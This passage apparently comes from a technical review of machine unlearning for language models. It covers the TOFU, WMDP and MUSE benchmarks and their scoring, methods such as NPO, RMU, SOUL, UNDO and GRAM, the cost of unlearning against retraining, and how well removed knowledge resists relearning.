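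To test whether the forget loss reveals this gap, Zhao and colleagues removed one digit at a time from a small classifier of handwritten digits. Four methods ended with nearly the same loss on the removed digit, between 4.37 and 4.40, and all four misclassified every example of it. Their outputs on those examples nonetheless differed greatly in how far they were from the retrained model's:

| Method | Typical gap from the retrained model's raw outputs |
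|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.009 |
| NPO | 0.032 |
| Gradient difference | 0.038 |
| Ascent with overlap removed | 0.509 |

The last method subtracts from each ascent step the component along the retain gradients. It addresses the problem of shared weights most directly, but its outputs differed most from the retrained model's. Forget loss and accuracy alone would not have distinguished these four models.

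SimNPO's small gap is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because with β at 2.5 its weights had fallen to about 0.0001. This practically switched off the forget term, so the model stayed near the retrained one. NPO, with β at 0.1, kept substantial weights and behaved much like gradient difference. Swapping the two β values also swapped the methods' behaviour, so in this experiment β mattered more than whether the loss used a reference model.

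The formula is exact for linear regression, but for neural networks it is an approximation that holds only near the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues also tried it on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using a rough estimate of the two kinds of leverage made before unlearning began. The estimates partly predicted which retain examples gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO would disturb most, with rank correlations between 0.26 and 0.49 (1 is a perfect ranking). They did no better than simple measures such as each example's loss, and they could not predict how large the gap would be.

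## What did the tests introduced in 2024 show?

Before 2024, researchers who proposed an unlearning method usually designed their own test for it. Jang and colleagues used memorised passages from the Pile, Eldan and Russinovich used prompts about Harry Potter, and Yao and colleagues counted harmful replies, so their results were hard to compare. Three public benchmarks appeared between January and July 2024. TOFU uses invented authors, WMDP uses questions related to weapons and cyberattacks, and MUSE uses news articles and novels. On all three, the older methods either removed too little of the targeted material or damaged the model.

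### Invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues designed *TOFU* so that a retrained model would take little compute to produce. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. In a trial run with a simple prompt, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and book titles that often included "echoes" and "shadows". So for the final version, the researchers chose each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the titles from a list of real books.

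Because the authors are invented, no existing model contains information about them. The researchers fine-tuned two finished models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, by training them a little further on all 200 authors. The overlap between Llama's answers and the true ones rose from 36% to 98%. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. The researchers also fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model on only the remaining authors, to serve as the retrained model.

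### Scoring one question

One question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction. Fine-tuning teaches the model a particular wording of this answer, and unlearning may suppress only that wording. TOFU therefore measures the probability of a paraphrase, "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and compares it with five wrong answers in the same style, such as one that ends in "Romance":

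truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the paraphrased right answer

For an answer of *n* tokens with total probability *p*, the probability used here is *p*^(1/*n*), a kind of per-token average that avoids penalising long answers. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the right answer a per-token probability of 0.6 and the wrong answers an average of 0.45. The truth ratio is then 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. If unlearning brings both to 0.5, the ratio rises to 1, and the model no longer gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong answers get on average.

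The target is not a ratio of 1, however, but whatever the retrained model gives. It has never read about Montenegro but may still consider some genres likelier than others. TOFU computes the truth ratio for every question in the forget set with both models, then compares the two lists of ratios using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any cut-off, the test looks at the share of each list that falls below it, and it finds the cut-off where the two shares differ most. If that largest difference is *D* and each list has *n* ratios, then approximately

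forget quality = *p*-value = 2 × e^(−*n* × *D*²)

with a maximum of 1. A high value means that the test can't tell the two models apart. Researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

This score depends on the number of questions, which is a weakness. If *D* is 0.2, forget quality is about 0.4 with the 40 questions about two authors, which passes comfortably. With the 200 questions about ten authors, it is about 0.0007, which clearly fails, although the mismatch with the retrained model is the same. Larger forget sets may therefore seem harder to unlearn partly because they have more questions. A pass on the smallest set is also weak evidence that the two models match.

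The other score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine numbers. TOFU applies three measures to each of three groups of questions, which cover the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts. The measures are the probability of the right answer, its word overlap with the model's own answer, and a rescaled truth ratio. A single low number pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. If eight of the numbers are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72, but the harmonic mean is 0.3.

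### The first TOFU scores

Maini and colleagues tested four methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, gradient ascent with a KL retain term, and training the model to say it doesn't know. None of the four methods achieved meaningful forgetting while keeping the model usable.

When models had to forget two authors, they kept their utility, but forget quality never rose above 0.01 on Llama or 0.001 on Phi. Increasing the passes over the forget set from five to ten did not raise Phi's forget quality above 0.05. With 10 or 20 authors, some runs reached high forget quality, but utility fell severely, and some models produced gibberish after only two passes.

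Gradient difference did better than plain ascent, but its progress was unstable. Utility dropped sharply as forget quality rose, then recovered as forget quality declined. When Llama was forgetting ten authors, gradient difference did more damage on subjects that closely resembled the forget set. The model's answers about other fictitious authors deteriorated quickly, those about real authors less so, and those about general facts hardly at all.

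The KL term did not prevent collapse either. After two passes, a Llama model trained with it answered a question about the plans of an invented author, Raven Marais, by mentioning a book series and then repeating the word "running".

Collapse can raise forget quality. A model that writes gibberish may assign similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers, so its truth ratios can resemble those of the retrained model. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the low utility score to identify such models.

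### NPO by size of forget set

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on the same benchmark with Llama-2-7b-chat, and extended it to much larger forget sets.

| Share of authors to forget | Forget quality with NPO | Other methods above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Nearly perfect | Some |
| 5% | Above 0.05 | None |
| 10% | Above 0.05 with a retain term | None |
| 20% and 30% | Above 0.05 with a retain term | None |
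| 50% | About 0.001, or above 0.05 after tuning | None |
| 90% | Above 0.05 after tuning | None reported |

At 10%, NPO with a retain term also preserved most of the model's utility. Tuning at 50% and 90% meant raising the weight on the retain term to 5 and 12, respectively, which also kept utility above 0.55.

A stronger retain term sometimes improved forgetting. At 10%, raising its weight from 0 to 2 increased both scores, but raising it further to 5 lowered forget quality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain term preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the specific fact. The model then gives a fluent but wrong answer, much as a retrained model would.

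These scores somewhat overstate how well every method works, because Zhang and colleagues compared the methods at the point in training where each had its highest forget quality. A developer could not find that point without a retrained model. This way of choosing the point probably also explains why some older methods passed at 1% here but failed in the original TOFU experiments.

Forgetting 90% of the authors may also be easier than it sounds, because the model learned about all of them in one short round of fine-tuning. Moving its weights most of the way back to their values before fine-tuning would make it forget everyone, and a heavily weighted retain term could then reteach it the 20 authors it was meant to remember.

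By June 2024, there was little room left for improvement on the smallest task, forgetting 1% of the authors. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on it for a new method. On the 5% and 10% tasks, the new method's answers about the forgotten authors overlapped with the true answers about as much as the retrained model's did, while the older methods the paper tested produced mostly nonsense.

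### A proxy for dangerous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge that models acquire in pretraining, the long initial training on general text. The benchmark, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which academics and consultants wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. The conference version of the paper has 3,668 questions and introduces a method called RMU. Another version has 4,157 questions and describes a closely related method called CUT.

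Publishing questions about the most dangerous information would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to it, is close to it or forms one component of it. The researchers withheld 122 biosecurity questions they judged too sensitive. Two models they tested scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for the sensitive ones, at least in biology. A high score does not mean a model could help someone build a weapon, which would also require combining many pieces of knowledge in the right order.

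WMDP has no retrained model for comparison. The goal is to lower accuracy on the hazardous questions to about 25%, the result of random guessing, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, stays the same. A model retrained without the hazardous texts might well score above 25%, because its knowledge of general biology would help it rule out some options.

### How RMU works

The methods described so far mostly change the probabilities a model gives to words. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, changes its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, give its forget term as

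forget term = ‖ *h*(new model, forget text) − *c* × *u* ‖²

Here *h* stands for the activations at a chosen middle layer, *u* is a random list of numbers of the same length, and *c* sets the size of the target. The double bars with the exponent mean that the differences are squared and added up. The retain term keeps the activations on other text where they were in the reference model:

retain term = ‖ *h*(new model, retain text) − *h*(reference model, retain text) ‖²

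total loss = forget term + α × retain term

For example, suppose the layer has only two activations. A passage about a virus produces (2, −1), and the random target is (6, 8), so the forget term is 4² + 9² = 97. Training might move the activations to (5, 7), which reduces the forget term to 2. A passage about baking bread that used to produce (1, 3) might now produce (1.1, 2.9), so the retain term is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

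After this training, text on hazardous topics produces activations that the later layers were not trained to process, so the model answers incorrectly. Unlike gradient ascent, the forget term has a stopping point, because its gradient shrinks as the activations approach the target and becomes zero when they reach it.

Li and colleagues found that they needed to measure the loss at only one layer and update only that layer and the two before it, which saved enough memory to work on a model with 34 billion weights. CUT differs from RMU in its target. It compares the activations for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" the same topic, then shifts the activations on forget text in the direction from expert toward novice.

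The biology forget set consisted of the research papers on which the biosecurity questions were based, and the cybersecurity forget set consisted of relevant passages from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The retain set was text from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had also collected ordinary biology and computing texts for the retain set, but the method worked better without them, because the model could relearn the unwanted knowledge from text so similar to the forget set.

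### What RMU achieved

These are the accuracies on MMLU and on the two subjects that Li and colleagues chose for unlearning. The Zephyr-7B figures come from the published model's information page, *Zephyr RMU*.

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| Zephyr-7B, after RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
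| Yi-34B, after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

RMU lowered the scores on both subjects most of the way to chance, while MMLU fell by one point for the smaller model and four for the larger one. The older methods did much worse. Yao and colleagues' combination of ascent, mismatched answers and KL left Zephyr's biosecurity score at 59.5%, yet cut its MMLU score to 45.2%. It also lowered the model's rating on a conversation test from 7.33 to 1.00, whereas RMU lowered it only to 7.10.

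Damage to a single subject barely changes the MMLU average. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if each counts equally, losing 30 points in one lowers the average by about half a point. After CUT, Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its accuracy in virology and computer security, including on introductory material. Li and colleagues concluded that the method "unlearns too much". They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to general abilities.

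### Six criteria for news and books

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning could satisfy both the data owners who ask for deletion and the company that has to carry it out. The owners want the model to stop reproducing their text or answering questions about it, and to give no sign that the text was ever in the training data. The company wants to keep the model useful and to handle large requests and repeated ones.

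The researchers used BBC articles published after August 2023 and the Harry Potter novels. As in TOFU, they fine-tuned models that had not seen the material and built retrained models for comparison. Their forget sets were much larger than TOFU's, with 0.8 million tokens of news and 1.1 million of fiction. The retain sets were other news articles and pages about the novels from a fan wiki.

To measure reproduction, they gave the model the opening of a passage and scored the word overlap between its continuation and the original. They scored answers to questions about the text in the same way. For privacy, they simulated an attacker who tries to tell passages in the forget set from passages the model has never seen, by checking how unexpected the model finds their words:

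privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

AUC is the probability that a random passage from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one. For the retrained model, AUC is about 0.5. Before unlearning, it is near 0 on news because the model finds the forget set far more familiar, and leakage is close to −100%. If unlearning makes the forget set abnormally unfamiliar, AUC rises towards 1 and leakage towards +100%. Either extreme reveals that the text was in the training data. Lee and colleagues count leakage between −5% and 5% as a pass.

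They tested eight methods. Six were gradient ascent and NPO, each alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, and with a KL term. The seventh, task vectors, trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. The last is a version of Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method that adjusts the word probabilities while the model writes, without training a new model on replacement words. These are the results for news:

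| Model | Reproduction | Answers about forget set | Privacy leakage | Answers about retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2% | 0 |
| Ascent + retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| Ascent + KL | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1% | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 24.4% | 0 |
| NPO + retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |
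| NPO + KL | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8% | 55.8 |
| Harry Potter method | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6% | 28.3 |

Ascent and NPO on their own left the model unable to answer questions about either set. Ascent on its own was also the only method that came near the target range for privacy. With NPO and retain training combined, the model almost stopped reproducing the articles but could still answer many questions about them.

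Lee and colleagues describe task vectors as especially effective at removing memorisation, but the scores show almost no effect. They also say that every method reduces utility by at least 24%, but their own figures include smaller losses and, for task vectors on news, a slight gain.

On the novels, ascent with KL and NPO with KL came fairly close to the retrained model in forgetting. The retrained model scored 14.3 for reproduction and 28.9 on questions about the novels, compared with 16.0 and 21.9 for ascent with KL, and 17.0 and 25.0 for NPO with KL. But the score on the retain set fell from 66.9 to 37.2 for ascent with KL and to 44.6 for NPO with KL, and no method passed the privacy test.

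The rule for ending each run makes the results for novels harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues stopped ascent and NPO after the first pass in which the retain score was below the retrained model's, or after ten passes. On the novels, the original model scored 66.9, already below the retrained model's 74.5, so the rule would stop a run after one pass unless unlearning improved the model. A shorter run or a lower learning rate might have done less damage.

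### Larger and repeated requests

Lee and colleagues then increased the news forget set in steps from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. The retain scores of ascent, NPO and their variants declined as the set grew.

To imitate requests that arrive over time, MUSE split the 3.3 million tokens into four equal parts and had the model forget them one at a time. The retain scores tended to fall significantly with each request. Jang and colleagues had found that forgetting four groups in turn barely affected average accuracy, but those groups totaled only about 26,000 tokens, less than a hundredth as much text. Dividing a request into parts may help with a few dozen short passages, but the MUSE results give no reason to expect the same for a newspaper's archive.

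### Recently taught facts

Both TOFU and MUSE test how well a model forgets material it has just learned in fine-tuning. This makes it practical to retrain a model without that material for comparison, but it may also make the task easier. A fact from pretraining has had much longer to become connected with other knowledge, and the developer has no earlier copy of the model that knows everything except that fact.

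Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge in models that process both images and text. They matched real faces with invented people and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and taught the models the invented material by fine-tuning. In both models they tested, performance on the fine-tuned material dropped sharply within the first pass, while performance on the pretrained material declined much more slowly under identical NPO settings.

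They also argue that fine-tuned knowledge can be forgotten without harming earlier knowledge, by restoring the weights from before fine-tuning. For pretrained knowledge, they prove under certain assumptions that forgetting must reduce performance on other concepts, and that the minimum reduction grows roughly with the square of the amount of forgetting required. The proof depends on those assumptions, and the experiments used images, which vary more than sentences do. Even so, the proof and experiments together are a good reason not to assume that a method will do as well on pretrained facts as on TOFU.

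The ranking of methods was also very different on Chew and colleagues' own benchmark, which uses real-world knowledge and new test questions. Of nine methods, NPO came last on both models, while gradient difference came first on one and second on the other. They searched for suitable settings for each method separately, because the ranking can depend on which settings the methods share. RMU clearly beat ascent with KL at a learning rate of 0.00001, but ascent with KL won by a wide margin at 0.00005. Many earlier comparisons, including the original TOFU experiments, used one learning rate for every method.

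WMDP avoids the problem of recently taught facts because its models learned the hazardous material in pretraining. But none of the three benchmarks both tests the removal of pretrained knowledge and compares the result with a model retrained without that knowledge. Doing both would require pretraining the same model twice.

### What multiple choice leaves out

To score a model on WMDP, researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the letters A, B, C and D and take the most probable one as its answer, so they do not have to read anything the model writes. Accuracy near 25% could mean that the knowledge is inaccessible, or only that a damaged model keeps choosing the same letter.

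Fan and colleagues argue that researchers have often overstated success because they relied on such questions. They examined twelve unlearning methods and listed how earlier studies had evaluated them. None of those studies had used open-ended questions to test whether a method made a model forget the WMDP material.

When Fan and colleagues looked at written answers, they found that methods like NPO often left the model unable to produce sensible text on the forgotten subjects, which multiple-choice accuracy did not reveal. RMU and similar methods better preserved the model's ability to write. Multiple-choice tests can also miss a real change in how a model responds to users, because a model that has learned to decline questions about weapons may still rank the correct letter highest.

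### Where the scores stand in 2026

TOFU and WMDP remain standard tests. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. On WMDP, researchers still compare new methods with RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower biosecurity and cybersecurity accuracy than RMU on two models, Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B, and slightly higher MMLU accuracy. Such improvements have to be small because RMU had already brought Zephyr's biosecurity accuracy within about six points of chance and lowered its MMLU accuracy by only one point.

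Wizwand's *Knowledge Unlearning on WMDP Bio (test)*, an online table of reported scores from January 2026, gives an idea of the range. It does not explain how comparable the test conditions were, so small differences mean little. These are some of its entries, with Zephyr-7B as the starting model:

| Method | Biosecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7% | 58.1% |
| Ascent, no retain set | 24.7% | 25.3% |
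| Ascent with retain set | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| RMU, no retain set | 25.8% | 25.5% |
| RMU with retain set | 31.9% | 57.2% |
| NPO with retain set | 63.2% | 57.6% |
| SimNPO | 27.1% | 47.4% |

The two models with the lowest biosecurity scores do no better than guessing on MMLU either. Ascent and NPO with a retain set kept nearly all of the model's general knowledge but left its biosecurity score almost unchanged.

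## How much cheaper than retraining is it, and what does the saving leave out?

By definition, no approximate method can come closer to the retrained model than retraining does, so the case for gradient-based unlearning depends on its cost. Three of the early papers claimed large savings, each against a different alternative:

| Work | What the saving compares | Claimed saving |
|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Computation to forget 32 passages, against pretraining a model of the same size | 3,500,000 times |
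| Eldan and Russinovich | About one GPU-hour of fine-tuning, against more than 184,000 to pretrain Llama 2 7B | About 184,000 times |
| Yao and colleagues | Computing time for unlearning, against reinforcement learning from human feedback | About 50 times |

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind those people prefer.

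### What the ratios count

Jang and colleagues estimated computation with a standard formula:

computation = 6 × tokens processed × number of weights

Two of the six operations compute the model's predictions and four compute the gradient. The paper's 2.7B model needed about 11 updates on 32 passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 69,000 tokens in total. The paper's estimate for pretraining OPT corresponds to 300 billion tokens. Both models have the same number of weights, so the saving is the ratio of the token counts, about 4.3 million. The paper gives 3.5 million for this model, but by its own figures that ratio belongs to the 1.3B model.

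This count includes only the updates, but the stopping rule also requires measurements. Computing extraction likelihood exactly as defined requires the model to write a continuation from each of 190 cuts in a passage, up to about 20,000 tokens per passage. Writing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one. Scoring the 32 passages once could take three times as much computation as the whole unlearning run, and setting the limits from 10,000 held-out passages could take nearly a thousand times as much, though the developer only sets the limits once per model. Even with these measurements included, unlearning would take thousands of times less computation than pretraining.

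The hour Eldan and Russinovich report covers fine-tuning but not the use of GPT-4 to compile the dictionary and grade the answers. Comparing the compute needed for unlearning and retraining also means little unless both give the same result, and their model could still answer trivia questions about Harry Potter nearly as well as before. Retraining without the books and the pages about them would presumably have removed much more.

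Yao and colleagues' 2% figure compares unlearning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is itself a short stage after pretraining, so it doesn't indicate how unlearning compares with retraining. Their unlearned models also mostly gave blank or meaningless replies to harmful prompts, while reinforcement learning from human feedback is meant to produce useful ones.

### An invented budget

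Suppose that retraining a model takes 200,000 GPU-hours, and that a publisher asks the developer to remove 500 articles. One run of gradient ascent on the articles takes one GPU-hour. A KL retain term on the same amount of other text adds about 1.3 hours, because the frozen reference model has to process that text as well. These are the other costs, all invented:

| Task | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Searching the training data for copies and near-copies | 2,000 |
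| 20 trial runs with different settings, 2.3 hours each | 46 |
| Testing the 20 resulting models, 5 hours each | 100 |
| Repairing damage with ordinary training on 0.05% as much text as in pretraining | 100 |
| Total | 2,246 |

The search is set at 1% of the training compute because O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) used slightly less than that to filter a pretraining dataset in *Deep Ignorance*. Retraining would require the same search, which brings its total to 202,000 GPU-hours. Unlearning therefore uses about 90 times less compute than retraining. Comparing only one ascent run with retraining would have given a factor of 200,000.

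The saving shrinks further if requests keep arriving. Handling twelve requests in a year with separate unlearning runs would take about 27,000 GPU-hours, including the searches. One retraining at the end of the year would cover all twelve and take 224,000 GPU-hours, only about eight times as much. If the developer could search once and reuse the results, retraining would take about 41 times as much compute as unlearning. These figures leave out staff time and any damage that the tests miss.

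### Spending more computation on each step

A developer can also use extra computation to reduce collateral damage. Jia and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, did this by returning to curvature, which Guo and colleagues had used to delete data from linear models. Instead of the full Hessian, SOUL estimates only one curvature value for each weight:

change in a weight = −(step size) × slope / estimated curvature

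SOUL caps each change, since a curvature near zero would otherwise produce an enormous step. It repeats its update throughout the unlearning run, whereas Guo and colleagues take a single Newton step. It also works with existing losses such as gradient difference.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the forget loss rises with a slope of 1 in each. The model is at a minimum of the retain loss, whose curvature is 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second. An ordinary ascent step of 0.1 on both weights raises the forget loss by 0.2 and the retain loss by about 0.5. If the curvature estimates are accurate, the scaled step moves the first weight by only 0.001 and the second by 0.1. Two scaled steps raise the forget loss by about as much as the ordinary step, but raise the retain loss by only about 0.02.

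Jia and colleagues reported that SOUL improved forgetting and preserved the model's other abilities better than ordinary optimisers did. It needs modest extra computation and memory to estimate curvature periodically and store one value per weight. But it still starts from weights trained on the unwanted text, and later experiments suggest that this limits what any short run can remove.

### Training a new model on the unlearned model's outputs

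In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested how much the starting weights matter. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on English only, to serve as the retrained model. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's token probabilities on text in both languages, until the two almost agreed.

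Judged by outputs, this is close to perfect unlearning. But when the researchers trained the model on Korean again, it recovered the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A model that started from random weights and imitated the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. A second experiment, in which the model was meant to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, showed the same pattern.

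Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, called the teacher. Developers don't normally have a retrained model to use as the teacher, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned one. They made it with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token on forget text. They then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the teacher's outputs on the original training data. The new model resisted relearning much better than the teacher, and in some cases nearly as well as the retrained model.

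The quality of the teacher affects how well the distilled model resists relearning. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher had 62% accuracy on the problems it was supposed to keep after RMU, and 80% after MaxEnt. The model distilled from the RMU teacher was less resistant to relearning than the one distilled from the MaxEnt teacher, but more resistant than the RMU teacher itself.

This approach saves a lot of labelling. Retraining requires someone to check the whole training set for unwanted text, but here the developer has to label less than 0.01% of it. But it saves little computation, because the new model needs about as many training steps as the original did.

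To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of starting from random weights:

starting weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random noise

α determines how much of the old model is kept, and β sets the size of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus a little noise. The undamaged model then serves as the teacher, and the damaged copy trains on the teacher's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the whole training set once.

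The more UNDO damaged a model, the better the model resisted relearning, but the longer it took to repair. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. At α = 0.6, recovery required about 35% of the pretraining data in the language experiment and 20% in the arithmetic one. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the retrained model's resistance with what Lee and colleagues describe as 60% to 80% of the compute.

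That saving may be smaller than it looks, because it is measured in training steps. In distillation, the teacher also has to process every batch, which by the usual formula adds about a third to the computation when teacher and student are the same size. If distillation and retraining also use the same batch size, as they did in the arithmetic experiment, 60% to 80% of the steps takes 80% to 107% of the computation needed for retraining. The clearer advantage over retraining is that the developer has much less data to label.

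UNDO was less successful on an existing model, Gemma-2-2B, with the hazardous-knowledge questions from WMDP. Google had trained this model on 2 trillion tokens, but Lee and colleagues could afford only 300 million for the repair, or 0.015% as many. They could not use much damage, as these MMLU scores show:

| α | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
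| 0.6 | 25% |

At 0.6, the model did no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues used 0.25, which made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning, but the balance between resistance and general ability was similar to that of other robust methods. They attribute this to too little repair training. If Gemma needed the same share of its pretraining data as the small models did at 0.6, repair would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, over a thousand times what they used.

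### Can unlearning be both cheap and robust?

These results support a more general argument that no method can robustly remove a capability from a trained network using little compute. Each capability depends on weights that also support other behaviours, so a short unlearning run can change how the model responds while leaving most of the underlying structure in place. A little further training then restores the capability. Removing it robustly would require rebuilding that structure, and the compute needed would depend on how much of it has to change.

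The imitation experiment is the best evidence for this. Training the bilingual model to match a retrained model's exact outputs did not make it robust, even though those outputs are a better target than any developer would have in practice. A poorly chosen forget loss therefore can't explain the failure. The Gemma results also fit the argument, since a repair that used little compute allowed only mild damage and brought only a modest gain.

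The argument doesn't hold for every kind of model, since Guo and colleagues' certified removal from a linear model was almost 900 times faster than retraining. Their guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, but nobody has proved that a robust method that needs little compute is impossible for deep networks.

The capabilities in these experiments were also very broad. Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training text, so removing it unsurprisingly meant rebuilding much of the network. Ilse Varnholt's address appears in three documents and might depend on far less of the network. Lee and colleagues did not test single facts, so their results don't show how much compute it would take to remove one.

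Distillation is also a practical exception, because developers often distil large models into smaller ones that need less compute to run. If the smaller model starts from random weights, unlearning the large one first adds only a short run. The developer could then get robust removal with little extra compute, although only in the smaller model. The argument therefore seems strong for broad capabilities in a model that the developer wants to keep, and much weaker in other cases.

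### Filtering the training data

A developer who knows in advance what a model should not learn can leave that material out of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues did this for the biology knowledge that WMDP tests. They had a language model compile a list of suspicious terms from papers in WMDP's forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining data, stayed in without further checks. In the full version of the filter, a small classifier reviewed the rest.

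The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours. The classifier accounted for 0.83% of the computation used to train one model. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models showed no loss of general ability and scored close to chance on fill-in-the-blank questions about hazardous biology.

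Filtering was slightly less effective on multiple-choice questions than circuit breaking, a method applied after training that, like RMU, scrambles activations on the target topic. But the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say that existing safeguards added after training consistently fail within several hundred steps.

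The low cost of filtering also leaves out several drawbacks. The strictest filter removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the pretraining data, and much of that was presumably harmless. The models were also weaker than leading models of their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing knowledge in the prompt, the filtered models could still use it. And a developer who finds a gap in the filter after training has to retrain the model to close it.

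### Removable modules

Filtering also gives every user the same restricted model. A vaccine laboratory might need the virology that the developer wants to keep from the public, and serving both would mean training two models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) to serve both from one training run.

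GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. The layer's output is the sum of its main part and whichever modules are switched on:

output = main part + (virology module, if on) + (cybersecurity module, if on) + …

When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module is on and always learns from it. In the main experiment, the main part of the network learned from only about half of the virology batches, so most of the specialised knowledge should collect in the module. On general text, the main part always learns, and a random module is sometimes switched on so that the main part works well with or without it. To remove the virology knowledge, the developer deletes the virology module.

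Roland and colleagues scored each model's knowledge of a subject by how much ordinary training it would take to reach the same loss. A score of 1 means the model predicts text on that subject as well as a fully trained ordinary model. A score of 0.6 means it does as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Even a model that has never seen a subject scores above zero, because general knowledge of the language helps it predict the text.

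The first test of GRAM used children's stories sorted by topic. On topics it was meant to keep, the model scored 0.95, compared with 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. On one removed topic, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 with filtering.

They then trained a model with 800 million weights on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM again came close to matching filtering. It used no more compute than training one ordinary model, while filtering needed a separate run for each of the five combinations tested. The possible saving in compute is larger, because four modules can be on or off in 16 combinations, according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

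A simpler alternative did about as well as GRAM in most tests. The researchers trained a model on general text only, then trained a small adapter for each subject. But unlike GRAM's modules, these adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once.

GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels. Filtering treats an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the model still learns from it. The filtered models scored 0.85 on removed subjects, compared with 0.60 for GRAM, where lower is better. Roland and colleagues suggest that once a module specialises in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. This could be a considerable saving, since checking every document is one of the main costs of filtering.

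The evidence on relearning is more limited. GRAM resisted further training about as well as filtering did, and much better than MaxEnt, but the test used only about 0.5 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 600 times as many against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues found that resistance increased with model size, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, but they trained each of the two largest sizes only once. The increase is partly because the attacker's data stayed the same while larger models trained on more text.

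Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. Some hazardous knowledge may be too closely tied to ordinary science for a module to separate, and filtering has the same problem. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

Both filtering and GRAM require developers to choose the subjects before training. They can do that for virology, but not for Ilse Varnholt's address if she asks for its removal a year after the model's release. They would then have to unlearn the address in the existing model or leave it out when they next retrain.

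## Was the knowledge removed or only hidden?

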